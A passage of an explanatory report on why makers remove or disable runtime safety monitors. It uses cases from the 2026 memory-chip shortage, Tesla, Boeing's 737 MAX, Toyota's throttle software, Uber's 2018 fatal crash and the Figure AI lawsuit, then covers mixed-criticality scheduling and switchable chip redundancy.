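In 2026, a shortage of memory chips made one of the resources that monitors need much more expensive. Memory manufacturers had moved production towards AI data centres, which pay more than carmakers do. S&P Global reports that one older type of car memory cost about 70% more in January 2026 than a year before. By June, prices for car-grade memory had risen about 180% in three months, according to Chinese state television figures cited by 失魂引 (2026), in *电车要崩？*

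If memory makes up half the cost of the $8 monitor, a rise of that size would bring the cost to $15.20. The company would save $9.2 million by cutting the monitor, instead of $2 million, and society would still lose $14.8 million. The company would be deterred only if the probability of a $100 million recall were above 9.2%, up from 2%.

Estimates of the memory cost per car vary widely. The bank Wells Fargo put it at $50 to $110, under 1% of the cost of a car's parts, according to a Chinese news digest, 每日新闻摘录's *内存价格飙升300%!车企面临成本压力,AI“争夺战”下供应危机或持续数年* (2026). But the Chinese electric-car maker NIO said higher memory prices had added about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) to the cost of each car by the second quarter, according to 张's *存储芯片涨价冲击汽车业，车企如何破局* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is the total for a typical car and the second is an increase for cars with a lot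 of electronics. The typical car may be the better guide to the industry. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) concludes that even a 300% rise in memory prices has a limited effect on the total cost of a car.

Even a limited effect can be serious for carmakers with thin margins. The parts supplier Bosch estimates that higher prices for memory, circuit boards and capacitors will raise the cost of a petrol car with only basic driver assistance by 2,000 to 3,000 yuan in 2027, according to Yicai Global. That is about equal to the average profit per car calculated above. For cars with the most advanced driving and cockpit electronics, Bosch expects an increase of 20,000 to 25,000 yuan.

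Carmakers responded partly by raising prices. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, raised the price of its optional God's Eye B driver-assistance package from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan. General Motors expected its costs to rise by $1.5 billion to $2 billion, largely because of components such as memory. Tom's Hardware reports that GM forecast a 0.3% rise in new-vehicle prices for the year, or $150 on a $50,000 car. GM had earlier expected prices to stay flat or fall slightly.

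Other companies changed their products or their supply contracts. According to 张, some Chinese carmakers made advanced driver assistance a paid option instead of standard equipment, and some rewrote software to use less memory. Ford and GM signed long-term supply agreements with Micron. S&P Global expects carmakers to build more of their expensive models if the shortage worsens, because those models earn enough to cover the extra cost.

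There is no documented case of a maker cutting a safety function or a monitor because of the shortage. Making driver assistance optional comes closest, but a buyer who declines the package loses the driving feature along with whatever monitors it, so the feature doesn't run unmonitored.

Tesla has cut memory that a monitor might have used. In November 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the planned AI4.5 car computer would have 24 GB instead of 32 GB because memory was too expensive. 박 (2026), in *"메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, reports that Musk expected little loss of performance because the computer was limited more by the speed of its memory than by the amount. Tesla has also reduced the planned memory of its AI6 chip, intended for Optimus, from 216 to 144 GB. These figures don't show how much memory Tesla had set aside for monitors. In early December, The Information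 reported that Tesla had cancelled AI4.5 because of the limited memory speed, so the 24 GB version may never be used in a car.

Phone makers have reduced memory more sharply. The largest version of Xiaomi's Redmi Note went from 12 GB to 8 GB, and one Vivo model now starts at 4 GB instead of 8 GB, according to 财联社's *从智能手机到特斯拉汽车* (2026). A maker would struggle to spare 1.5 GB of a 4 GB phone's memory for a compressed language model, and might leave out both the model and its guard. Removing only a 60 MB guard would free too little memory to solve the problem, but the maker would have more reason to remove a guard of several hundred megabytes.

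S&P Global argues that removing driver-assistance features saves carmakers little money while creating safety and reputational risks. The same may be true of many small monitors, which would make the lack of documented cuts less surprising. Cuts may also not have appeared yet, because the shortage has lasted only about a year and cars take several years to design. Zhang Xiang, an industry analyst quoted by 每日新闻摘录, warned that carmakers might respond with hidden cuts, such as cheaper parts or less memory in non-core systems. If a maker quietly dropped a monitor in 2026, outsiders might learn of it only from an employee, a close inspection of the product or an accident investigation.

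## Cases in which safety features were removed or left out

During an earlier chip shortage in 2021, Tesla reportedly removed a backup controller from the steering of some cars. Investigators, courts and journalists have described other cases of companies removing safety features or leaving them out. Money and scarce parts explain only some of these cases. Two of the products, an airliner and a Toyota saloon, ran conventional software rather than neural networks, but their makers faced the same kind of decision as the maker of a delivery robot.

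### Tesla's second steering controller

In late 2021 Tesla built some Model 3 and Model Y cars in Shanghai with one electronic control unit in the steering rack instead of two, according to a CNBC investigation summarised by Euronews (2022). The unit turns movements of the steering wheel into commands for the power steering. CNBC relied on two anonymous employees and internal correspondence. The change reportedly affected tens of thousands of cars, which Tesla shipped to customers in China, Australia, Britain, Germany and elsewhere in Europe.

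Tesla reportedly left out the second steering unit to meet its quarterly sales goals while chips were scarce. The company regarded the unit as a backup that its Level 2 driver assistance did not need. Employees noted in internal discussions that Level 3 would require both units, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Excluded Unneeded Steering Part in Model 3/Y to Bypass Chip Shortage* (2022).

This reasoning fits the automation levels, because at Level 2 the driver is the backup. Stumpf (2022) points out in *Tesla Quietly Removed Steering Components From New Cars Over Chip Shortage* that these cars still have a physical link between the steering wheel and the rack, so a driver should be able to steer without the second unit. The effect on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, was less clear. If the only unit fails while Autopilot is steering through a bend, the driver has to notice and take over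 at once.

No known rule required the second unit. Tesla's customer service in China told the news site ThePaper that "every vehicle we deliver must meet national regulations", according to Pandaily's *Tesla China Responds to Rumors It Cut Steering Component From Some Cars*. Tesla did not deny the removal in that reply, and the cars could meet regulations without the second unit. Stumpf could not get a comment because Tesla had closed its press office.

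Tesla reportedly made the decision within a few weeks. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at IHS Markit, told CNBC that most carmakers spend at least 1,000 hours testing such a change, which can take more than four months. Tesla's staff discussed telling customers and decided against it, although the company had publicly announced an earlier decision to remove radar.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto also shipped cars without a safety function during the same shortage, but it told the buyers. In October 2021 it offered customers a car with three radars instead of five and promised to install the other two within months. Pandaily reports that, until then, the car could not warn of vehicles crossing ahead. Li Auto gave the buyers a lifetime warranty as compensation.

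The motive is fairly well supported for a case that rests on a leak, since CNBC had documents as well as witnesses. The coverage does not link any accident to the missing unit. About a month after these cars left the factory, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's existing cars would become self-driving through a software update. If self-driving requires a second steering unit, Tesla would have to install one in every affected car, which could be expensive.

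### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

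Comparing the two sensors would have been a simple monitor that needed no extra sensor. A disagreement would not have shown which sensor was wrong, just as a mismatch between two processor cores in lockstep does not show which core is wrong, but it would have been a good reason for MCAS to stop pushing the nose down.

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft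 crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times, killing all 157 people on board.

The aircraft was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's findings, Boeing had certified the alert as standard equipment but failed to disclose that it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing explained in 2019 that a supplier's software had tied the alert to an optional display, so it worked only for airlines that had bought the display. The original fault looks like a mistake, but Boeing's engineers discovered it in 2017 and the company chose to wait for a later software update. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight. Even a working alert could only have warned the pilots, not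 stopped MCAS.

Boeing also decided against a third check, synthetic airspeed, which it already used on the larger 787. This system calculates the aircraft's speed from other measurements and compares the result with the speed sensors' readings to help detect false ones. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained to the company in 2019 that managers had rejected it for the 737 MAX because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. It is uncertain whether the system would have prevented either crash.

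A monitor can cost far more than its parts if people have to be trained to respond to it. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. On an order of 200 aircraft, a new warning that made the training necessary would have cost Boeing $200 million, even if the software had been free.

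Certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, should have caught the reliance on one sensor. But Boeing had optimistically assumed that pilots would overcome any malfunction of MCAS, although most of them barely knew it existed. This made the software look less dangerous, so Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. A carmaker could make a similar error under ISO 26262, where the ASIL depends partly on how well people can control a hazard.

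Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee accepted this and argued that the regulations must be flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff had received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews, so their account of what Boeing built is stronger evidence than a leak would be.

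Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. A fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020) gives the failure of a single sensor in each crash as one reason for a bill to reform aircraft certification. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the plane's two sensors and stay inactive when they disagree.

The evidence that cost was a motive varies by missing feature. It is strongest for synthetic airspeed, which an engineer complained was left out because of cost and training, though this is one person's account. The missing alert appears, from the known facts, to have been a software mistake that Boeing was slow to correct. The engineers who decided to use one sensor underestimated the hazard, and the company was under heavy schedule pressure. It's hard to say how much each of these contributed to the decision.

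### Toyota's electronic throttle

In September 2007 Jean Bookout lost control of the speed of her 2005 Toyota Camry while leaving a highway in Oklahoma. She pulled the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark, but the car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In Bookout v. Toyota, the plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

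Their main software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer specialising in small built-in computers. He and his team had studied Toyota's confidential source code for about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (Barr, 2013) describes 24 programs, called tasks, that should all run whenever the engine does. One of them, named Task X in court, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran most of the safeguards. If Task X stopped, another task would keep driving the throttle motor with the last command it had received. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph after Task X stopped, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

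Barr found gaps in several layers of runtime oversight:

- **Memory protection.** The main processor's memory had no circuit to detect and correct flipped bits. Toyota's software kept second copies of many important values so that it could notice a corrupted one, but it kept no second copy of the throttle command.
- **Task monitoring.** Barr's results list 15 of the 24 tasks whose failure went undetected in at least one vehicle test. The car's watchdog timer, which should have reset the computer, caught only one of the 24.
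- **Stack monitoring.** The stack is an area of memory that programs use for temporary data, and an overflow can corrupt other data. Toyota had told NASA that the software used 41% of it at most, but Barr calculated 94%. No monitor checked for an overflow while the car was running.
- **The second processor.** The car had a separate chip to check the main processor. It lacked a rule to reset the main processor when the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing.

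The processor also had no memory protection to contain an overflow, according to *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article on the technical evidence.

NASA had examined the same software earlier at NHTSA's request. The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* covers automated searches for programming errors, mathematical models of the throttle and measurements of how long tasks take. NASA's engineers found 7,134 violations of 35 industry coding rules. They found no fault they could link to a wide-open throttle that did not respond to the driver and left no error code.

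Barr argued at trial that NASA had been short of time, had not seen all the code and had relied on false information from Toyota. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that sympathises with the plaintiffs, reports that Toyota told NASA by email that the 2005 Camry's memory could correct flipped bits. Barr also stressed that NASA had not ruled out a software cause.

The two investigations conflict less than they appear to. NASA searched for the cause of real incidents and didn't find one in the software. Barr showed that if one software task, called Task X, stopped, the car could accelerate and the monitors might not detect the failure. Neither investigation established what happened in Bookout's car. Barr said he could not identify the specific defect with certainty and that restarting the car would have erased the evidence. He considered an undetected failure of Task X more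 likely than not, but some other software specialists reject that conclusion.

In October 2013, a jury awarded the plaintiffs $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Oklahoma law requires this finding before a jury can add punitive damages (Horvitz & Levy, *Oklahoma jury hits Toyota with $3 million in compensatory damages*, 2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide whether to award any.

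Toyota's expert had told the court that the throttle system had layers of protection. He described one check, which runs on the second processor and reacts to changes in braking, as a deliberate safeguard. Barr replied that a driver who was already braking when Task X stopped would have to take their foot fully off the brake before this check worked, which few people would do in a speeding car. Ishii, a Toyota engineer, said in a deposition that all automotive software contains bugs and that the question is whether a bug is important.

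Barr's slides suggest that Toyota saved money, because memory without error correction and slower processors generally cost less. That is an inference from typical prices, and the slides cite no document in which Toyota made such a choice. Some of his other findings make cost a less convincing explanation. The cheaper 2005 Corolla did monitor its stack, and the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog. The missing braking rule would have cost $0.00 per car by Barr's estimate, because the chip already had the memory, the computing time and the signals. (He was counting parts, so the engineering time would have been extra.)

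Poor coordination explains these gaps better. Ishii testified that Toyota neither received the second processor's source code from its supplier nor reviewed the software's design. One engineering team at Toyota may not have known what another had built.

No binding rule required the missing monitors. The industry's coding guidelines were voluntary, and the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, six years after this Camry.

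### Uber's self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so her death resulted from a flaw in the software's design rather than a hardware fault.

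A second braking system, an immediate emergency stop or an attentive person might still have saved the pedestrian. Uber had removed or weakened all three, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a different reason for each.

**Volvo's emergency braking.** The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warns of a collision and brakes for pedestrians, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

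Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

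The technical conflict was real, but Uber had solved it by December 2018, nine months after the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. The NTSB reports no evidence that Uber left the conflict unsolved earlier to save time or money, though it may have done so.

Because of false alarms, Uber's software waited one second before braking when it detected an emergency, which gave it time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. If the software then calculated that braking could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

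The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. The one-second delay used up nearly all of that time, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. From the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking at once within that limit, it would still have been travelling at roughly 30 to 35 mph when it reached Herzberg. Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed after the crash, and at that setting the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. This rough calculation ignores any lag in the brakes and the extra moment she would have had to move. The delay and the braking limit both made the ride smoother when the software raised a false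 alarm, but they also made real emergencies more dangerous.

The NTSB's final report on the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg separates Uber's own braking from Volvo's, and it attributes only the delay in Uber's software to concern about false alarms. Early coverage made false alarms look like the whole explanation. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour.

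Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this change let it put more test cars on the road. This is the clearest example in the crash of a company giving up oversight because a resource was scarce, although the resource was staff rather than computing power.

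The remaining operator streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but no system that used it to monitor the operator in real time. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in under a year. A live warning could have reached this operator before the crash.

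The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors.

Almost no rules restricted Uber. At the time, the United States had no federal safety standard for automatic emergency braking or automated driving systems. Arizona asked companies for a written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside, and it had no process for verifying those statements. The systems that federal standards did require stayed on.

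Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber said it regretted Herzberg's death and promised to "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, each car carried two people, Volvo's braking stayed on and a camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. Its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't prove that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

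### Drivers who switch assistance off

Uber's engineers weakened their braking system because they feared false alarms, and some drivers do something similar. In a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists, 21.3% said they disable automatic emergency braking. Many complained that such systems are too aggressive and cause more trouble than they prevent. Nearly 18% avoid lane-keeping assistance, according to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech*.

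The survey company Censuswide chose a nationally representative sample, but a car dealership paid for the research and the drivers reported their own behaviour. The article doesn't specify whether these drivers leave the braking off permanently or only in certain situations, such as tight car parks, so the share of journeys without emergency braking could be much lower than a fifth.

Suppose automatic braking would prevent 100 collisions a year in a fleet if every driver left it on. Even if only 21.3% of drivers always turned it off, and they otherwise drove like everyone else, it would prevent only about 79. The maker would have paid for the hardware in every car but lost about a fifth of the benefit because of how the software behaves. Spending more to reduce a monitor's false alarms might then prevent more collisions than adding another monitor that drivers also dislike.

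These drivers are not short of memory or power, and they save no money by switching off the automatic braking. A rule requiring the hardware would not stop them unless it also covered the off switch.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most recent case involves an AI robot, but it is so far only an allegation. Figure AI is a US company that builds general-purpose humanoid robots. In November 2025 its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court in California. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims it rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

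Gruendel's complaint describes impact tests in which Figure's F.02 robot generated more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. It also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep into a steel refrigerator door (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Gruendel says that he prepared a detailed safety plan before a funding round and that the company gutted it once the money arrived. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024.

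Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

If Gruendel is right, the scarce resource was time. A company valued at $39 billion could afford a monitor for each robot, but investors may have expected it to sell robots soon. But the reported allegations concern safety planning in general and do not establish that Figure removed a particular monitor. As a dismissed employee, Gruendel also has a personal stake in the outcome. The case could become much more informative if the court makes internal documents public, as happened with Toyota's.

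### Comparing the cases

Among the makers, the evidence of a parts shortage is strongest for Tesla, and the evidence of a staff shortage is strongest for Uber. Neither company had to break a known rule to save on parts or staff.

| Case | What was missing | Reason | Rule that might have prevented it | What followed | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | One of two steering control units | Chip shortage and sales goals | None known for Level 2 | No accident reported; possible retrofit for Level 3 | Fairly strong: two employees and internal correspondence, but no public documents |
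| Boeing: sensor comparison | MCAS used one of two sensors | Underestimated hazard; schedule pressure | FAA certification, which the aircraft passed | Two crashes, 346 deaths on board; redesign | Mixed |
| Boeing: disagreement alert | Did not work on about 80% of aircraft | Software mistake, left for a later update | FAA certification | Boeing corrected it after the crashes | Weak for cost |
| Boeing: synthetic airspeed | Cross-check of the speed sensors | Cost and pilot training | None known | Internal complaint in 2019 | Moderate: one engineer's account |
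| Toyota, 2005 Camry | Error-correcting memory, adequate task monitoring, stack monitoring | Unknown; possibly poor coordination | Voluntary guidelines only | $3 million verdict, then a settlement; cause of the crash disputed | Weak: an expert's inference |
| Uber: Volvo's braking | Switched off in self-driving mode | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | No federal standard | One death; Uber restored it | Strong for technical reasons |
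| Uber: delayed braking | One second without braking | False alarms | No federal standard | Uber removed the delay | Strong: Uber's own explanation |
| Uber: second operator | One person instead of two | More test cars | No state or federal rule | Uber restored the second person | Strong: Uber's own explanation |
| British drivers, 2026 | Emergency braking switched off | Many find the systems too aggressive | Rules on hardware don't control its use | Unknown | Moderate: self-reported |
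| Figure AI, 2025 | Safety proposals, allegedly rejected | Allegedly, speed to market | None identified | Lawsuit; Figure denies the claims | Weak so far: one side's allegation |

These cases cannot show how often makers cut monitors, because each one became public through an accident, a leak or a lawsuit. Five companies are known to have cut a safety feature, but the total could be 50 if one case in ten becomes public, or 5,000 if only one in a thousand does.

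The way these cases were selected also makes them unrepresentative. Investigators look into crashes, so features whose absence killed someone are overrepresented. A monitor that was removed without causing harm, or that an engineer saved from a budget cut, would probably never appear in such a table. American companies may be overrepresented too, since US courts and congressional committees can force a company to hand over its emails and source code.

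## How a running system drops its monitor under overload or low power

In most of those cases, people decided in advance to leave a safety feature out of a product. A monitor can also stop for a tenth of a second and then resume, because the scheduler skips it when the product's computer is overloaded. The scheduler uses each task's rank, called its criticality, to decide which tasks to drop.

### Two time budgets for one task

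This line of research began with *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007), written by an engineer at Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics. To guarantee that every task meets its deadline, engineers need to know the longest time each task can take, but tests reveal only the longest time anyone has observed. That may be good enough for a minor task. For a task whose failure could bring down an aircraft, engineers write extra tests to provoke the slowest behaviour, or even count processor instructions, and the figure usually grows as they demand more certainty. Vestal therefore gave each task several time budgets, one for each level of assurance.

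In three real avionics systems, the official time budgets exceeded the longest measured times by 21%, 72% and 34% on average, which means much of the reserved time normally goes unused. Vestal's analysis lets less critical tasks count on some of it. He estimated that the three processors could then take on 11%, 42% and 59% more work with every deadline still guaranteed. He had to guess some of the budgets because nobody had collected the data for this purpose. He wrote that the main motive was to run more software on less hardware.

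Vestal's paper contains no rule for dropping tasks. That rule came a few years later, according to Burns and Davis's survey, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (2022). *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, by Baruah, Burns and Davis, works out its mathematics. In the simplest version, every task has either high or low criticality, and each high-criticality task has a normal and a pessimistic time budget. All tasks run while each stays within its normal budget. As soon as a high-criticality task exceeds its normal budget, the scheduler drops all the low-criticality tasks so that the high-criticality tasks have enough time to use their pessimistic budgets.

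Burns and Davis say that a well-built, highly critical system should never have to drop tasks. The rule for dropping them mainly helps engineers prove that the critical tasks would still meet their deadlines if the normal budgets were wrong. In less critical applications, which they say include cars, the scheduler may actually drop tasks during operation. They also note that realistic benchmarks are scarce, so it's hard to tell how often this happens in products.

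### The delivery robot's 100 milliseconds

Suppose the delivery robot repeats its work every 100 milliseconds, once for each camera image. Its computer has one processor core and runs three tasks in each cycle.

| Task | Normal time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (the camera network) | 50 ms | 80 ms |
| Monitor that checks the perception | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Voice interface | 20 ms | 20 ms |
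| Total | 90 ms | 120 ms |

On a quiet street, the robot has 10 milliseconds to spare. On a crowded one, perception may take 80 milliseconds, which puts the total 20 milliseconds over the limit. Dropping either the monitor or the voice interface brings the total back to exactly 100 milliseconds. Both take the same time, so the system drops whichever has the lower criticality. If it drops the voice interface, a customer hears a stutter, whereas without the monitor the robot keeps talking but nothing checks its camera output.

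An engineer might also rate both low, since neither steers the robot. The simple rule then drops both, even though the processor will have 20 milliseconds left over, exactly what the monitor needs.

The rule can also act too early, because it applies as soon as perception exceeds its normal budget of 50 milliseconds. All three tasks would still fit if perception took 60 milliseconds, but at the 50-millisecond mark its finishing time is unknown. On a street where every image takes 60 milliseconds, a low-criticality monitor might never run. Burns and Davis describe schemes that postpone the switch for as long as possible, which would help here.

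The system also has to restart the tasks it drops. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, criticise a model that stops them permanently, because hardly any task is so unimportant that a product can do without it after one brief overload. A common remedy is to restart dropped tasks when the processor is next idle. The robot's single core would be idle at the end of most cycles, so its monitor could restart quickly. A computer that shares its tasks among several cores may never be completely idle, so its designers need another rule for when to restart them.

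### How critical a monitor is

Arguably, a monitor should have the same criticality as the hazard it guards against. If the robot could injure someone by misreading a kerb, the check on its kerb detection matters as much as the detection itself. Overload also tends to happen when dangerous errors are more likely. Suppose crowded streets overload the computer in 5% of images, and half of the dangerous perception errors happen in those images. If the scheduler dropped the monitor only during overload, the monitor would run on 95% of images but could catch at most half of the dangerous errors.

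The main argument against a high rating is that a high-criticality monitor needs its own pessimistic time budget. If the robot's monitor needed the 21% margin from Vestal's first system, its budget would rise from 20 to about 24 milliseconds. Adding 80 milliseconds of perception would bring the cycle to 104 milliseconds, which is too long even without the voice interface. The maker would have to buy a faster chip, simplify the monitor or slow the robot down. A high rating also usually requires more careful development, which may be hard to achieve if the monitor is itself a neural network. And if a maker rates every task as critical, the scheduler can't drop any of them.

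Part of this disagreement comes from the word "criticality". Graydon and Bate found that researchers use it to mean how carefully engineers must develop a task, how much harm follows if the task misses its deadline, and how confident engineers are in its time budget. These can differ, since a check for corrupted memory may need very careful development yet do no harm if it runs a second late. The harm from lateness can also change with the situation, so the kerb check matters less while the robot is parked.

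The car industry's safety grades, called ASILs, are a poor guide to what a scheduler may drop. Burns and Davis discuss an example, given in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) and elsewhere, of a function that can have a low ASIL under ISO 26262 because the dangerous situation is unlikely, even though the consequences would be severe. The standard also lets engineers meet a strict requirement with several different components that each have a lower grade. A monitor may well be one of those components, and if the scheduler drops it because of its low grade, the safety argument for the whole function no longer holds.

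It therefore seems better to rate an application's importance separately from its development grade. Burns and Davis describe a scheme in which designers also give each application an importance level, and the scheduler drops the least important first. The robot's maker could then rank the monitor above the voice interface without changing the monitor's development grade. In the 100-millisecond example, that would keep the monitor running without extra hardware, provided the 20-millisecond budget is reliable.

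### Checking fewer images

The survey lists several things a scheduler can do instead of dropping a task completely, such as letting it finish if it has already started, moving it to another processor, giving it less computing time or running it less often. Running a monitor less often is easy to implement, but how much protection the system loses depends on how the maker does it.

Suppose the perception network misreads a hazard that stays in view for five images, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching the error in any image it checks. If these chances are independent, the monitor catches the hazard at least once with probability

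- 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% if it checks every image,
- 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 63% if it checks a random fifth of the images,
- 90% if it checks exactly every fifth image.

Checking each image with a 20% chance catches fewer hazards than checking every fifth image. If a hazard is in view for five images, random checking skips all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), while regular checking always covers one of them. This advantage shrinks for hazards that pass more quickly. If the hazard is in view for only four images, regular checking catches it 72% of the time.

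The 99.999% figure is almost certainly too high, because misses tend to come in runs, just as false alarms do. If the monitor fails on one image of a pedestrian in a dark coat on a dark street, it will probably fail on all five, because the conditions that caused the first failure are still present. The extra checks then add little. The table compares independent errors with two kinds of persistent errors. In each row, the monitor catches 90% of bad images on average.

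| How the monitor's errors behave | Every image | Every fifth image | A random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 99.999% | 90% | 63% |
| It never catches 5% of hazards; otherwise independent | 95% | 90% | 62% |
| It catches a hazard in all five images or in none | 90% | 90% | 61% |

The case for checking every image is weaker when errors persist from one image to the next. With independent errors, regularly skipping checks multiplies the missed hazards by 10,000, but in the middle row it only doubles them, and in the last row it makes no difference. A maker would have to use real recordings to measure which row is closest to the truth.

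Skipping images also delays the alarm when the monitor does catch the hazard. With a check every fifth image, the first check comes 200 milliseconds late on average and 400 at worst. The robot travels 30 to 60 centimetres in that time.

Checking less often also doesn't solve the overload by itself. It cuts the monitor's average time from 20 to 4 milliseconds per cycle, which saves energy, but the worst case is still 120 milliseconds in a cycle when the monitor runs. If the maker split each check into five pieces of 4 milliseconds, the worst case would be 104 milliseconds, which is still too long. The robot might then skip the check whenever perception runs late, so the monitor would check mostly the easy images.

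### A chip that can switch off its own redundancy

Some hardware has a monitor that can be deliberately turned on and off. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) designed a neural-network processor for satellites, where radiation often flips bits. In performance mode, the two halves of its calculating units work on different parts of the image. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation, one a clock cycle behind the other, and the chip compares the results. If they differ, it repeats that part of the work.

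The design takes 15% more area than the unprotected version, far less than full duplication. Most of the overhead is in time and energy, and only while redundancy is on. Redundancy mode took 70% to 90% longer and used 88% to 123% more energy, depending on the type of network layer. For a common type of layer, the unprotected chip used 4.45 microjoules, performance mode used 5.0 and redundancy mode used 9.4.

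Tedeschi and colleagues tested the protection by simulating 100,000 faults in each of several runs. In the unprotected design, between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. In redundancy mode, only 0.20% to 0.25% did, and the chip corrected every error it detected. They give no such figures for performance mode, but it keeps some protection because the chip always corrects errors in its memory connections and runs three copies of its small control unit. Like lockstep, neither mode would help if the system failed to detect a pedestrian.

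The robot's maker would be tempted to leave redundancy off. In the team's simulation of a small image network, redundancy mode took 77.5% longer than performance mode. With the same slowdown, the robot's perception would take 89 milliseconds on a normal image, up from 50, and 142 milliseconds on a difficult one.

Another processor on the chip changes the mode by writing a value into a register (a small piece of control memory) while the accelerator is idle. Because the application works the same way in either mode, an engineer who wants longer battery life could change the mode in an update without the camera network's developers noticing.

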